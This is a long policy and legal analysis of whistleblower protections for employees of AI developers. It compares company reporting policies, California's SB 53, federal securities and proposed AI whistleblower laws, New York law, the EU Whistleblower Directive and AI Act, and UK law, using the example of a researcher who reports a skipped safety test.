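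OpenAI recognises in its policy that the law in the European Union may also protect public disclosure when nobody acted on an earlier report, when there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or when the person reasonably believes that going to an authority would lead to retaliation or the destruction of evidence. Staff there can also report to national and EU authorities, whose channels have included an online tool for reports about AI since November 2025.

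Anthropic's RSP is weaker than OpenAI's reporting policy on reports to regulators, but stronger on public speech. Its section on reporting noncompliance lists only internal recipients and board members, and promises protection from retaliation without mentioning outside authorities. But Anthropic has promised in writing not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly, while OpenAI's reporting policy doesn't mention such clauses. The best policy would protect reports to regulators and also rule out using non-disparagement clauses in this way.

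Neither document says what employees may tell an outside evaluator. Anthropic lets the organisations that review its Risk Reports publish anything except confidential information, including complaints about how the company treated them, but it gives staff no matching right to contact the reviewers. The question arose at OpenAI when one of the three dismissed researchers said that the company had objected to his conversations with outside safety organisations. OpenAI describes the case as one of mishandled information.

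Companies could settle much of this in advance by listing the evaluators staff may speak to, the subjects they may discuss and who can approve anything further. Without such a list, a researcher who answers an evaluator's question about the missing test has to guess whether she is cooperating with a review or leaking.

### The companies' case for confidentiality

OpenAI gives trade secrets and national security as the reasons for its confidentiality agreements. Anthropic also cites legal obligations, public safety and individual privacy as reasons it may redact its public Risk Reports.

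The public safety reason for confidentiality can apply even when an employee's concern is correct. If the researcher told a newspaper that a model had launched without a cyberattack test, and explained which weaknesses the test would have looked for, she would also be telling criminals which weaknesses to try first. A regulator could receive the same details without that risk. Companies can also reasonably worry that staff will argue less freely if a colleague might publish their messages.

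None of this justifies forbidding criticism. Sen. Chuck Grassley's office made a similar distinction when describing his proposed federal bill on AI whistleblowers, saying it was meant to let people who see wrongdoing speak up, not to end non-disclosure agreements or companies' right to confidentiality.

Letting companies decide what counts as secret can also keep the public from learning about safety incidents. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that for now AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, drew a similar lesson from the dismissals. Koch runs AIWI, so he is an advocate as well as an observer. Nolan's claim is slightly too strong, because Hugging Face announced its breach before OpenAI said anything, and California now requires reports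 on some incidents. It is nearly true of incidents that harm nobody outside the company, since nobody else knows they happened.

Public pressure can work when the rules are weak. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies respond to it because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys, which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. OpenAI's quick retreat over vested equity fits his argument, but it also depended on one person's willingness to risk nearly $2 million, which is not a dependable safeguard.

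### Reporting inside or outside first

According to AIWI, 75% of successful SEC whistleblowers first reported internally, as did the people in 95% of documented retaliation cases. These percentages describe different groups, so they don't establish that internal reporting is dangerous.

The 75% figure comes from the SEC's data for 2021 and covers only people who eventually went to the SEC. It leaves out anyone who told a manager about a problem, saw it fixed and went no further. The share of all reporters who start inside their company is therefore probably higher than 75%.

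The origin of the 95% is less clear. In December 2025 AIWI described it as the share of retaliation cases "documented by the SEC". A month later AIWI cited research by Kohn and others, in which internal whistleblowers accounted for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. These may be the same finding or two separate ones. Stephen Kohn leads the National Whistleblower Center, and his law firm represented the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI. He knows the field well, but lawyers like him earn their living by representing people who go to regulators.

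An example shows why the starting share matters. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing, 100 of them suffer documented retaliation, and 95 of those 100 had reported internally first.

| Share of all reporters who start inside | Retaliation rate, inside first | Retaliation rate, outside first | Inside risk compared with outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 95 of 750 (12.7%) | 5 of 250 (2%) | 6.3 times as high |
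| 90% | 95 of 900 (10.6%) | 5 of 100 (5%) | 2.1 times as high |
| 95% | 95 of 950 (10%) | 5 of 50 (10%) | The same |
| 98% | 95 of 980 (9.7%) | 5 of 20 (25%) | 0.4 times as high |

If 95% of people report internally first, they would make up 95% of retaliation cases even when internal and external reporting carry equal risk. The alarming result in the top row comes from combining the 75% and 95% figures, which assumes that successful SEC whistleblowers are typical of everyone who reports.

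Other problems bias the figures in different directions. A worker who told her manager in March, reported to the SEC in June and lost her job in July counts as having reported internally first, even if the SEC report caused the dismissal. People who report internally also tend to have emails showing that the employer knew, so their cases are easier to document. But an anonymous report to a regulator really is safer if the employer never learns of it. The figures also combine signed complaints to managers with anonymous hotline messages, which probably carry very different risks.

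The statistics show that internal reporting does not guarantee safety, but they do not show how much safer the researcher would be if she reported outside the company. AIWI's advice is more moderate than the National Whistleblower Center's warning against internal channels. It recommends consulting an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern, and then deciding what to do. It also suggests asking whether senior managers are likely to know about the problem already, whether fixing it would hurt the company commercially, and what happened to the last people who spoke up.

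For the skipped test, an internal report makes more sense if the launch team made a mistake that its leaders don't know about, because the company can run the test within days and no regulator could. Going to a lawyer and the Attorney General makes more sense if the researcher has evidence that executives knew and launched anyway, because an internal report would then warn the people she is accusing. She can also report internally and externally at the same time, since OpenAI doesn't require notice of an outside report. One reason to consider this is that the US Dodd-Frank Act's protection from retaliation doesn't cover people who have reported only internally.

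### Help for insiders

AIWI, which began in 2024 and operates under the German charity Whistleblower-Netzwerk, runs a Contact Hub that connects insiders with specialised non-profits and with lawyers who work free of charge. It also offers defence grants for AI whistleblowers and publishes advice on digital privacy. Psst.org, a separate non-profit, supports whistleblowers across the technology industry. Its co-founder, the lawyer Jennifer Gibson, was one of the experts who reviewed OpenAI's 2024 policy.

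AIWI's Third Opinion service is for insiders who are not yet sure that they have a concern. They can anonymously ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information, and they choose the experts together with AIWI. The researcher could ask how much a missing cyberattack evaluation would normally weaken a launch decision. The answer might persuade her that the omission was trivial, making an investigation unnecessary, or that it was serious enough to pursue.

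Trade-secret rules limit the service. The immunity covers what she tells a lawyer or an official, but not what she tells an independent expert, so she has to keep the question general. If it is very general, the answer may be too vague to use. If the concern depends on a secret detail, she should speak to a lawyer first.

An employee who wants advice from a whistleblowing charity should first contact it from a personal device, outside work systems. A record of the message could identify her before she has decided whether to report anything. OpenAI's security team examined the phones of three researchers it later dismissed.

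## Legal protection in the United States

No single US law protects everyone who warns about a dangerous AI system. If the researcher who reported the skipped cyberattack test sued over her poor September review, her case would depend on where she works, what her job is, whom she told, and whether she had reason to think that skipping the test was illegal. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, protects some staff at some AI companies. Older employment and investor-protection laws cover some of what it leaves out.

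### Which companies SB 53 covers

SB 53's whistleblower rules apply only to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or started to train, a single model using more than 10^26 computing operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to the full text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

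In January 2026, LawAI listed OpenAI and xAI as the known frontier developers. The list was probably incomplete, because AI companies usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons.

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*; Radar Digital, 2026, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*). A colleague clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong. Most of these models therefore fall below the 10^26 threshold even by SB 53's broad method of counting.

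"Most" allows for a few models above the threshold. In the same thread, Vladimir Nesov guessed that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. Anthropic has also prepared compliance frameworks for SB 53, so the law probably covers it, although the company has not published a training compute total to confirm this.

| Company | Evidence on training compute | Likely status in December 2026 |
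|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | LawAI listed it as above the threshold | Large frontier developer |
| xAI | LawAI listed it as above the threshold | Frontier developer, and probably a large one since SpaceX bought it |
| Anthropic | Most 2026 models below the threshold, a few probably above | Probably a large frontier developer |
| Google and Meta | No confirmed totals | Unconfirmed, though both far exceed the $500 million revenue limit |

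An employee cannot easily check whether her company has ever trained a model above SB 53's compute threshold. If it has not, she has no claim under the law, even if her belief about the danger was reasonable.

The threshold also matters inside a covered company. SB 53's transparency rules mostly concern *frontier models*, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, but its whistleblower chapter defines danger in terms of *foundation models*, a wider class of general-purpose models with no minimum size. Suppose Anthropic has trained one model above the threshold and the skipped test concerned a smaller one. The researcher could still report a catastrophic danger from the smaller model, but skipping the test might not breach SB 53, because the law requires a published safety framework only for frontier models.

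Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, thinks the training compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs is too high. He said that relying on it alone had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25 since June. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes its training is more efficient, and he considers this larger effect reasonable.

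Lowering the threshold would bring in companies with fewer resources. Duties such as publishing safety frameworks would be a serious burden for them, but whistleblower protection would be a much smaller one, because it mainly requires a company not to punish people. The California Legislature could have protected staff at every AI developer and kept the threshold for the paperwork. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the Legislature can make them.

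### Who is a covered employee

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to covered employees, but nobody yet knows how broadly courts will read the phrase "addressing risk of critical safety incidents" in the definition of that term. LawAI notes that one listed incident is the theft of a model's weights that causes loss of property, so almost anyone in information security arguably addresses that risk. A narrow reading could include only the part of a safety team that works on catastrophic risk.

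The researcher probably qualifies if she runs evaluations on another model, but she may not if she works on image generation and came across the missing test by accident. The limit favours reports from people who understand the risks, but it leaves out engineers, product managers and assistants who may see the same launch records.

The lack of protection for contractors is a larger gap. AI companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, but neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower law covers them. A contractor who works full time for one company for years could argue in court that she is really an employee, but she would have to win that argument before the court considered the retaliation. Outside organisations that evaluate models get no protection either.

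### What she must believe

A covered employee must have "reasonable cause to believe" that her information shows one of two things:

- **Danger:** the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk.
- **Violation:** the company has broken SB 53's transparency rules, for example by making a materially false statement about catastrophic risk.

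The danger test is hard to meet because the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, and the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

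| What the employee fears | Does it meet the danger test? |
|---|---|
| A model gives expert help with a chemical weapon that could kill hundreds | Yes |
| A model attacks a power grid on its own, and more than 50 people could die | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model to carry out the same attack | No, because a human is in charge |
| A model escapes control and could kill 50 people | No, because the law requires more than 50 |
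| Hundreds of users could die in separate incidents over a year | No, because no single incident is large enough |
| An accident wipes $2 billion off the company's value | No, because lost equity does not count as property damage |

The entries in the table are for a danger that is also specific, substantial and foreseeable. LawAI worries that the difficulty of estimating harm will discourage people from reporting. That seems likely, since an employee would have to estimate how many people might die before knowing whether the law protected her.

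The skipped test measured whether the model could *help* people carry out cyberattacks. An attack directed by a person does not meet the danger test, however many people it kills, so the researcher would have to rely on the violation test. She would need reason to think that the company was a large frontier developer and that its published framework required the skipped test for this model. Her legal case would therefore depend more on the company breaking its own rule than on the possible harm to the public that the rule exists to prevent.

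### Whom she can tell

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports a problem to the state Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. The company cannot use a contract or policy to prevent these disclosures.

The list omits journalists, the public and outside evaluators, even in an emergency. It also omits the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' own incident reports. The law does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that the phrase includes members of Congress. A colleague who handles the report must also be a covered employee, so a report to a human resources officer with no role in safety might not be protected unless the officer has authority over the whistleblower.

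Under SB 53, an employee can use a large developer's anonymous internal channel if she believes *in good faith* that there is a danger or violation, but she can sue for retaliation only if she has *reasonable cause* for the belief. The law also does not stop a company from trying to work out who sent an anonymous report. Someone who sincerely misreads a chart could therefore make a proper report, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punishes her.

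A report to the Attorney General may not lead to action, even when SB 53 protects the person who made it. The office can sue a company that breaks the law's transparency rules, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it has no clear power to act on a danger that breaks no law.

### Proof, fees and injunctions

In a lawsuit, the employee must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that her report was a *contributing factor* in what the company did to her. The report need not be the only or main reason. The company must then show by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have done the same thing for legitimate, independent reasons.

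The researcher could point to good reviews before June, a bad one in September, and a message in which her manager complained about her report. The company might reply that she had missed two deadlines. Under an ordinary standard of proof, a court that found the explanations equally convincing would rule for the company. Here the company would lose, because it would need clear and convincing evidence. A poor review on its own may be too minor to support a claim, so the loss of her project would also matter.

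A court can order the company to pay a successful plaintiff's legal fees. It can also issue a temporary injunction, for example to restore a whistleblower's job while the case continues. To get one, she has to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and the judge must consider whether other staff would be afraid to speak up. The injunction stays in force during an appeal, though the company can still discipline her for unrelated conduct.

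The injunction may be the most useful part of the law because it can come before a case is decided. A researcher who wins two years later could recover her pay, but by then the model would be obsolete and her colleagues would probably have concluded that reporting concerns is risky. The state's penalty for retaliation is up to $10,000, which is trivial for a company with more than $500 million in revenue. LawAI expects deterrence to come mainly from employees' lawsuits, which can also lead to damages.

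### California's general whistleblower law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of a law or regulation. They can report it to a government agency, a person with authority over them, or any colleague with authority to investigate. In 2023 the California Supreme Court ruled, in a case about a nightclub worker's unpaid wages, that a report counts even if its recipient already knew about the violation. The law would therefore protect the researcher if she reported the missing test to the launch manager who had left it out.

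SB 53 made this older law much more useful at AI companies by making more conduct illegal. A large developer now breaks the law if it ignores its own framework, misleads the public about its compliance or fails to report a critical safety incident. Any employee can report these violations under section 1102.5, including the researcher who works on image generation. Being outside the "covered employee" category therefore matters mainly when something is dangerous but legal, because section 1102.5 does not protect warnings about such dangers.

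The burden of proof is the same as under SB 53, and a court can also award legal fees and grant an injunction. California presumes that an employer retaliated if it acts against someone within 90 days of certain protected reports, including those under section 1102.5. The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that it acted for another reason. In the example, the researcher reported on 15 June and received her review on about 15 September, about 92 days later, so she would probably have to prove the connection without the presumption.

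### Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Two federal laws protect people who report financial wrongdoing. They can cover a report of a skipped safety test if the company misled investors about it, for example by claiming that it tested every model before release.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, passed after the collapse of the energy company Enron, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report several kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules to a federal agency, Congress or a manager. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled that the Act also protects employees of a listed company's private contractors. A contractor testing models at Google could therefore have more protection for reporting that the company lied to shareholders than for reporting that a model endangers the public. An employee who wins a case under the Act can get her job back, with lost pay and legal costs.

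The Act's protection for a listed company's own staff applies at Google and Meta. It may now apply at Anthropic too. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026), a Romanian newspaper article, described the company in early December as recently listed on the stock exchange. An employee must complain to the US Department of Labor within 180 days of the retaliation. If the retaliation was a performance review received on 15 September 2026, the deadline would be 14 March 2027.

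The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 provides stronger remedies, including double back pay, and lets people sue directly in federal court. Staff of private companies can also use it. But it defines a whistleblower as someone who has reported to the SEC. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), Paul Somers, a vice president at a company that owns data centres, alleged that the company had dismissed him after he reported suspected securities violations to senior managers. He had missed the 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley, and the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that Dodd-Frank did not protect him because he had not reported to the SEC.

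The researcher's protection could therefore depend on when she contacts the SEC. She has no Dodd-Frank claim if the company dismisses her after she tells only her manager that investors have been misled, but she may have one if she writes to the SEC first and the company then retaliates because of what she reported. The ruling gives staff a reason to write to the SEC before they report internally, or at the same time, which is the opposite of what OpenAI's policy encourages. Section 1102.5 would still protect a California employee who reported internally, because securities fraud violates federal law.

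A separate law, the False Claims Act, covers fraud against the government. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) notes that the act allows a person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of any money recovered. If a company sold a model to a federal agency after falsely certifying that it had run a required test, the researcher might be able to bring such a case.

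### New York and other states

New York's general whistleblower law, section 740 of its Labor Law, fills two gaps in California's law. It covers many independent contractors as well as employees, and it protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if nobody has broken a law. LawAI notes that the danger can be to a single person. A New York employee who believed that a chatbot was encouraging one user to kill himself could be protected when a colleague in San Francisco would not be. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to notify their employer before going to a public body.

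New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, regulates the safety practices of large AI developers. It has no whistleblower section of its own. Its rules are due to take effect on 1 January 2027, after which staff in New York could report violations under section 740 of the state's Labor Law.

Most states protect only reports of illegal conduct, according to Sayidali and colleagues. In Utah, HB 286 would have required large AI developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back next session (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

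### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, S. 1792, in May 2025. It would protect people in every state who report either of two things:

- An *AI security vulnerability* is a lapse that could let outsiders, such as a foreign entity, steal or acquire AI technology.
- An *AI violation* is a breach of federal law connected with AI, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger that AI poses to public safety, public health or national security.

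The second half of the definition of an AI violation is the important change because it covers dangers that break no law, without requiring a minimum number of deaths. A person could report internally or to federal officials, including members of Congress. Someone who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department did not decide the case within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement, double back pay and compensation. An employer could not use a contract to remove these rights or enforce a private arbitration clause signed before the dispute.

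Accounts differ on whether the bill would protect contractors. Legal 500 lists current and former independent contractors among the people covered, while Sayidali and colleagues treat contractor coverage as an improvement in a later version. Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, introduced that version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

A missing test might not be enough even under this bill, because it shows that the company does not know how dangerous a model is, not that the model is dangerous. The researcher would be in a stronger position if she had also seen the model find serious software flaws during other work. If a federal law required the test, she could report the omission as a violation, but Congress has passed no such law.

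Employers can reasonably object that "substantial and specific danger" and "appropriately respond" are vague. Staff at AI companies constantly disagree about risk, and a jury would find it hard to tell a reasonable warning from a complaint by someone who lost an argument. Sayidali and colleagues reply that the danger standard has applied to federal employees for decades, and that courts have not required a catastrophe before someone can speak up. This answers the objection to "danger" well, but it does not address how a court would judge whether a company's response was appropriate. A mistake would do limited harm, however, because the bill would only stop the company from punishing the person who objected and would not let a court stop a launch.

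Sayidali and colleagues support the bill but think it has three significant gaps. Legal 500 also notes that the bill offers no financial reward, unlike the SEC's programme. Rewards could matter at companies where staff hold millions of dollars in equity, though they might also attract weak claims.

The Senate referred S. 1792 to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. If it has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The bill has support in both parties, so the change may not hurt it, but Grassley will lose his influence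 as chair of the Judiciary Committee.

### The laws compared

| Law | Who | What they can report | To whom | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Frontier developers' employees who deal with critical safety risks | Catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, some colleagues | Injunction, legal fees, other Labor Code remedies |
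| California section 1102.5 | All employees in the state | Any violation of law | Government agencies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | Damages, injunction, legal fees, penalty of up to $10,000 |
| New York section 740 | Employees and many contractors | Violation of law, or a substantial and specific public danger | Managers, public bodies | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | Staff of listed companies and of their contractors | Certain frauds and breaches of SEC rules | Federal agencies, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees |
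| Dodd-Frank | People who have reported to the SEC | Securities violations | SEC | Reinstatement, double back pay, legal fees |
| S. 1792 (not law) | Employees, and probably contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, security lapses, unaddressed dangers | Federal officials, Congress, managers | Reinstatement, double back pay, compensation |

### Whether federal law could override the states

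Federal law can *preempt*, or override, state law. As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no law preempting state AI rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists other routes the Trump administration has tried. An executive order in December 2025 told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House published a framework for a national standard. In July the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection, proposed a policy statement arguing that federal rules already override some state AI laws. None of these is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission has the power to preempt state law.

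The bill most likely to affect SB 53 is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House in July. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers about risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Whistleblower protection is not on that list, but SB 53's test for a violation depends on the state's transparency rules. If Congress overrode those rules, a report that a company had ignored its published framework might no longer describe a violation of California law. Section 1102.5 would still protect the researcher if the company had broken the new federal rules. It is unclear whether SB 53, which is already in force, would count as "new".

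Trahan released an outline of a rewrite on 19 November that would make the federal rules a minimum, leaving more protective state laws in force. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. A separate House draft, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state AI laws for three years but includes its own whistleblower protections. If Congress adopted it, staff in California could lose protection unless the federal provisions covered at least as much as the state rules they replaced.

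SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal government body. A secrecy term in a company's military contract could therefore override the right of a researcher on that project to go to the state Attorney General under SB 53.

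## Legal protection in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union and the United Kingdom each have a general whistleblower law that covers AI companies regardless of how much computing power they have used. Where an employee works matters because OpenAI has offices in Dublin and London, and Google DeepMind is based in London.

### Whom the EU Directive protects

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, sets minimum rules that each member state must write into national law. It protects people who learn of a breach through their work, including:

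- employees, trainees and volunteers
- self-employed people, and anyone working under contractors, subcontractors and suppliers
- shareholders and board members
- former staff, and job applicants who learn something during recruitment

The EU Whistleblower Directive covers contractors who test models for dangerous behaviour and engineers at firms that developers hire to evaluate them. California's SB 53 covers neither group. The Directive also protects people who confidentially help a whistleblower, and the whistleblower's colleagues or relatives who could suffer retaliation at work.

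The reporter needs reasonable grounds, though not proof, for believing that the information was true when she reported it and fell within the Directive's scope. A breach can be something that has happened or is very likely to happen, or conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without breaking its wording. Running a required safety test in a form no model could fail might be an example of such conduct.

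The Directive mainly covers breaches of EU law in listed areas, such as product safety, consumer protection, privacy and network security. It does not cover dangers that involve no breach, although member states can extend protection to such cases. It also leaves national rules on classified information and legal privilege in place, which could limit what a researcher on a military project may disclose.

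### When breaches of the AI Act came within its scope

A single sentence in the AI Act links the two laws. *Article 87*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, provides that the Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation". Under the Act's original timetable, in *Article 113*, Article 87 applied from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date.

The EU amended the AI Act a few weeks before protection for people who report breaches of it was due to begin on 2 August 2026. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed many duties, but it did not change the Act's general start date or amend any article between Articles 77 and 95. The changes took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The protection therefore began on 2 August, as planned.

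The amendments still affect what workers can report, because they delay the main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Until then, a worker who sees a company ignoring these requirements may have no breach to report. The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, so this problem does not arise for the companies that build the largest models.

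Skipping the cyberattack test could breach those duties. Developers of the most advanced models must address risks of large-scale harm, including "cyber offence", according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The researcher would not have to estimate how many people might die or judge whether a human would be directing the attack, as she would under SB 53's danger test.

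Her dates complicate her claim, however, because she reported on 15 June 2026, before Article 87 applied, and received her poor review in September, after it did. The Directive's test is what she reasonably believed about its scope *at the time of reporting*. She could argue that it already covered the AI Act as a product safety law. AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) takes that view, but the Commission's position was that protection would not automatically apply before August. A second report after 2 August would have given her a stronger claim over anything the company did in response to it.

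National law may be another weak point. A worker sues under her country's statute, and if that statute lists the EU laws it covers but omits the AI Act, her employer could argue that the statute does not protect her.

### Internal, external and public reports

The Directive requires member states to encourage people to report internally first where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter sees no risk of retaliation. Member states cannot make internal reporting a condition of protection, and a person who goes directly to a national authority or an EU body is protected equally.

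The rules for going to the press are much narrower. There are two routes:

1. She has reported to an authority, with or without an internal report first, and nobody took appropriate action within the legal time limits.
2. She reasonably believes that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, or that an external report would bring retaliation or has little prospect of success, for example because someone may destroy the evidence.

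Reporting to the company first and then to a regulator is slow. Suppose a worker in Dublin reports to her company on 1 October 2026. The company has seven days to acknowledge the report and then three months to give feedback, which takes her to 8 January 2027. If she then goes to a regulator, it has about three more months, or six in justified cases, so she might wait until mid-April or mid-July before speaking publicly. If she had reported to both on 1 October, she could have spoken publicly in January or April.

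OpenAI's EU appendix describes this route to public disclosure more loosely, as open to someone who has reported "internally and/or to a competent authority". Under the Directive's wording, an internal report alone is not enough. The law might therefore not protect a worker who relied on the appendix, waited three months for an answer and then called a journalist, unless her country's rules are more generous or the second route applied.

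### Retaliation and the burden of proof

The Directive lists dismissal, demotion, a transfer of duties and a negative performance assessment as forms of retaliation. The researcher's September review therefore falls within the list, whereas in California it might be too minor to support a claim on its own. The Directive also lists blacklisting across an industry, which could matter in a field with few employers.

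Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a worker who goes to court has to establish that she made a report and suffered a detriment, such as a bad review. The court must then presume that the detriment happened because of the report, and the employer has to prove that it had "duly justified grounds". Under California's SB 53, she would first have to show that her report contributed to the detriment, which is often the hardest step.

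California is stricter at the next stage because it requires employers to provide clear and convincing evidence, while the Directive sets no special standard. A company that has carefully documented an employee's missed deadlines might therefore win more easily in Dublin than in California. A company with a vague explanation and no records would probably lose in either place.

A person who reports under the Directive's rules does not violate a confidentiality agreement, and is not liable for disclosing a trade secret, if she had reasonable grounds to think the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach being reported. Unlike the US immunity for trade secrets, this protection also covers lawful public disclosures. She is not liable for how she obtained the information unless obtaining it was itself a crime. No agreement can waive these rights, including an arbitration clause signed before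 the dispute.

Member states must respect the presumption of innocence for people accused in a report, such as the launch manager, and their rights to be heard and to see their file. Member states must also penalise anyone who knowingly reports false information.

### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online whistleblower tool on 24 November 2025. The tool is for people with a professional connection to the developers the office supervises. According to the Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, they can report anonymously in any official EU language and attach documents. A secure inbox lets them follow the report's progress and answer questions without giving their name. Anyone can submit a complaint about an AI system through a separate tool, but they must identify themselves.

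AIWI reports that three dedicated staff members receive all reports made through the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool, and that they need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) explains that the AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether the matter is within its powers, and gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. AIWI advised on the channel's policies, so its favourable view is not fully independent, and it acknowledges that it cannot verify how the protections work in practice.

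The office can promise confidentiality, but it can't stop an employer from retaliating. Protection from retaliation comes from the law of the country where the person works. A researcher in San Francisco can use the tool, but EU law does not protect her from retaliation, and SB 53's list of recipients does not include an EU body. AIWI suggests that some US insiders could gain protection by also reporting to the SEC if their company misled investors.

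As with a company hotline, the details of a report to the AI Office can still reveal who sent it, through the questions the office asks the company. The office could reduce this risk by asking for the results of every test on several models.

The office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, eight months after the tool began sending it reports. On that date it also gained new powers over AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a chatbot. It can inspect premises in the EU, ask staff for explanations and order a company to keep its records. An early order to keep records would fill a gap in OpenAI's own procedure.

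The Commission's description of the tool gives no figures on its use. The Directive requires member states to provide yearly statistics on reports to their own authorities, where these are available centrally, but that duty does not cover the AI Office. Without knowing how many reports the office receives and how long it takes to answer them, a worker cannot judge whether it meets its deadlines.

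### The Code of Practice

The voluntary code that sets the EU's deadlines for incident reports also touches on whistleblowing. Its safety and security chapter asks signatories to promote a healthy risk culture. One example it gives, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025), is "annually informing workers of the Signatory's whistleblower protection policy" and making the policy readily available, such as on the company's website. Another is not retaliating against workers who give the authorities information about systemic risks.

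Because these are examples, a company can sign the code and keep its policy private. Of the nine developers in the institute's index, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI are on the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Of the five, Google, Mistral and xAI have kept their policies private. Meta refused to sign, claiming that the code restricts innovation, according to Euronews (2025). Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that did not sign must still obey the AI Act, and their workers have the same protection under the Directive.

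### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before member states had to put the Directive into national law. Its own rules come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added a chapter on whistleblowing to the Employment Rights Act 1996. A worker makes a *protected disclosure* if she reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of these:

- a criminal offence
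- a failure to comply with a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- danger to any individual's health or safety
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of the above

The wrongdoing can be past, present or likely. As in New York, a concern can fall under the danger category even if no law was broken, and there is no minimum number of victims. A missing test is harder to fit into this category because it does not by itself make danger likely, and tribunals have read "likely" to mean more probable than not.

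The legal obligation category may be more useful to the researcher because the Act applies even when the relevant law is another country's. If she reasonably believed that skipping the test broke the EU's AI Act or California's SB 53, a report to her employer in London could be protected, although the UK has no equivalent of either law.

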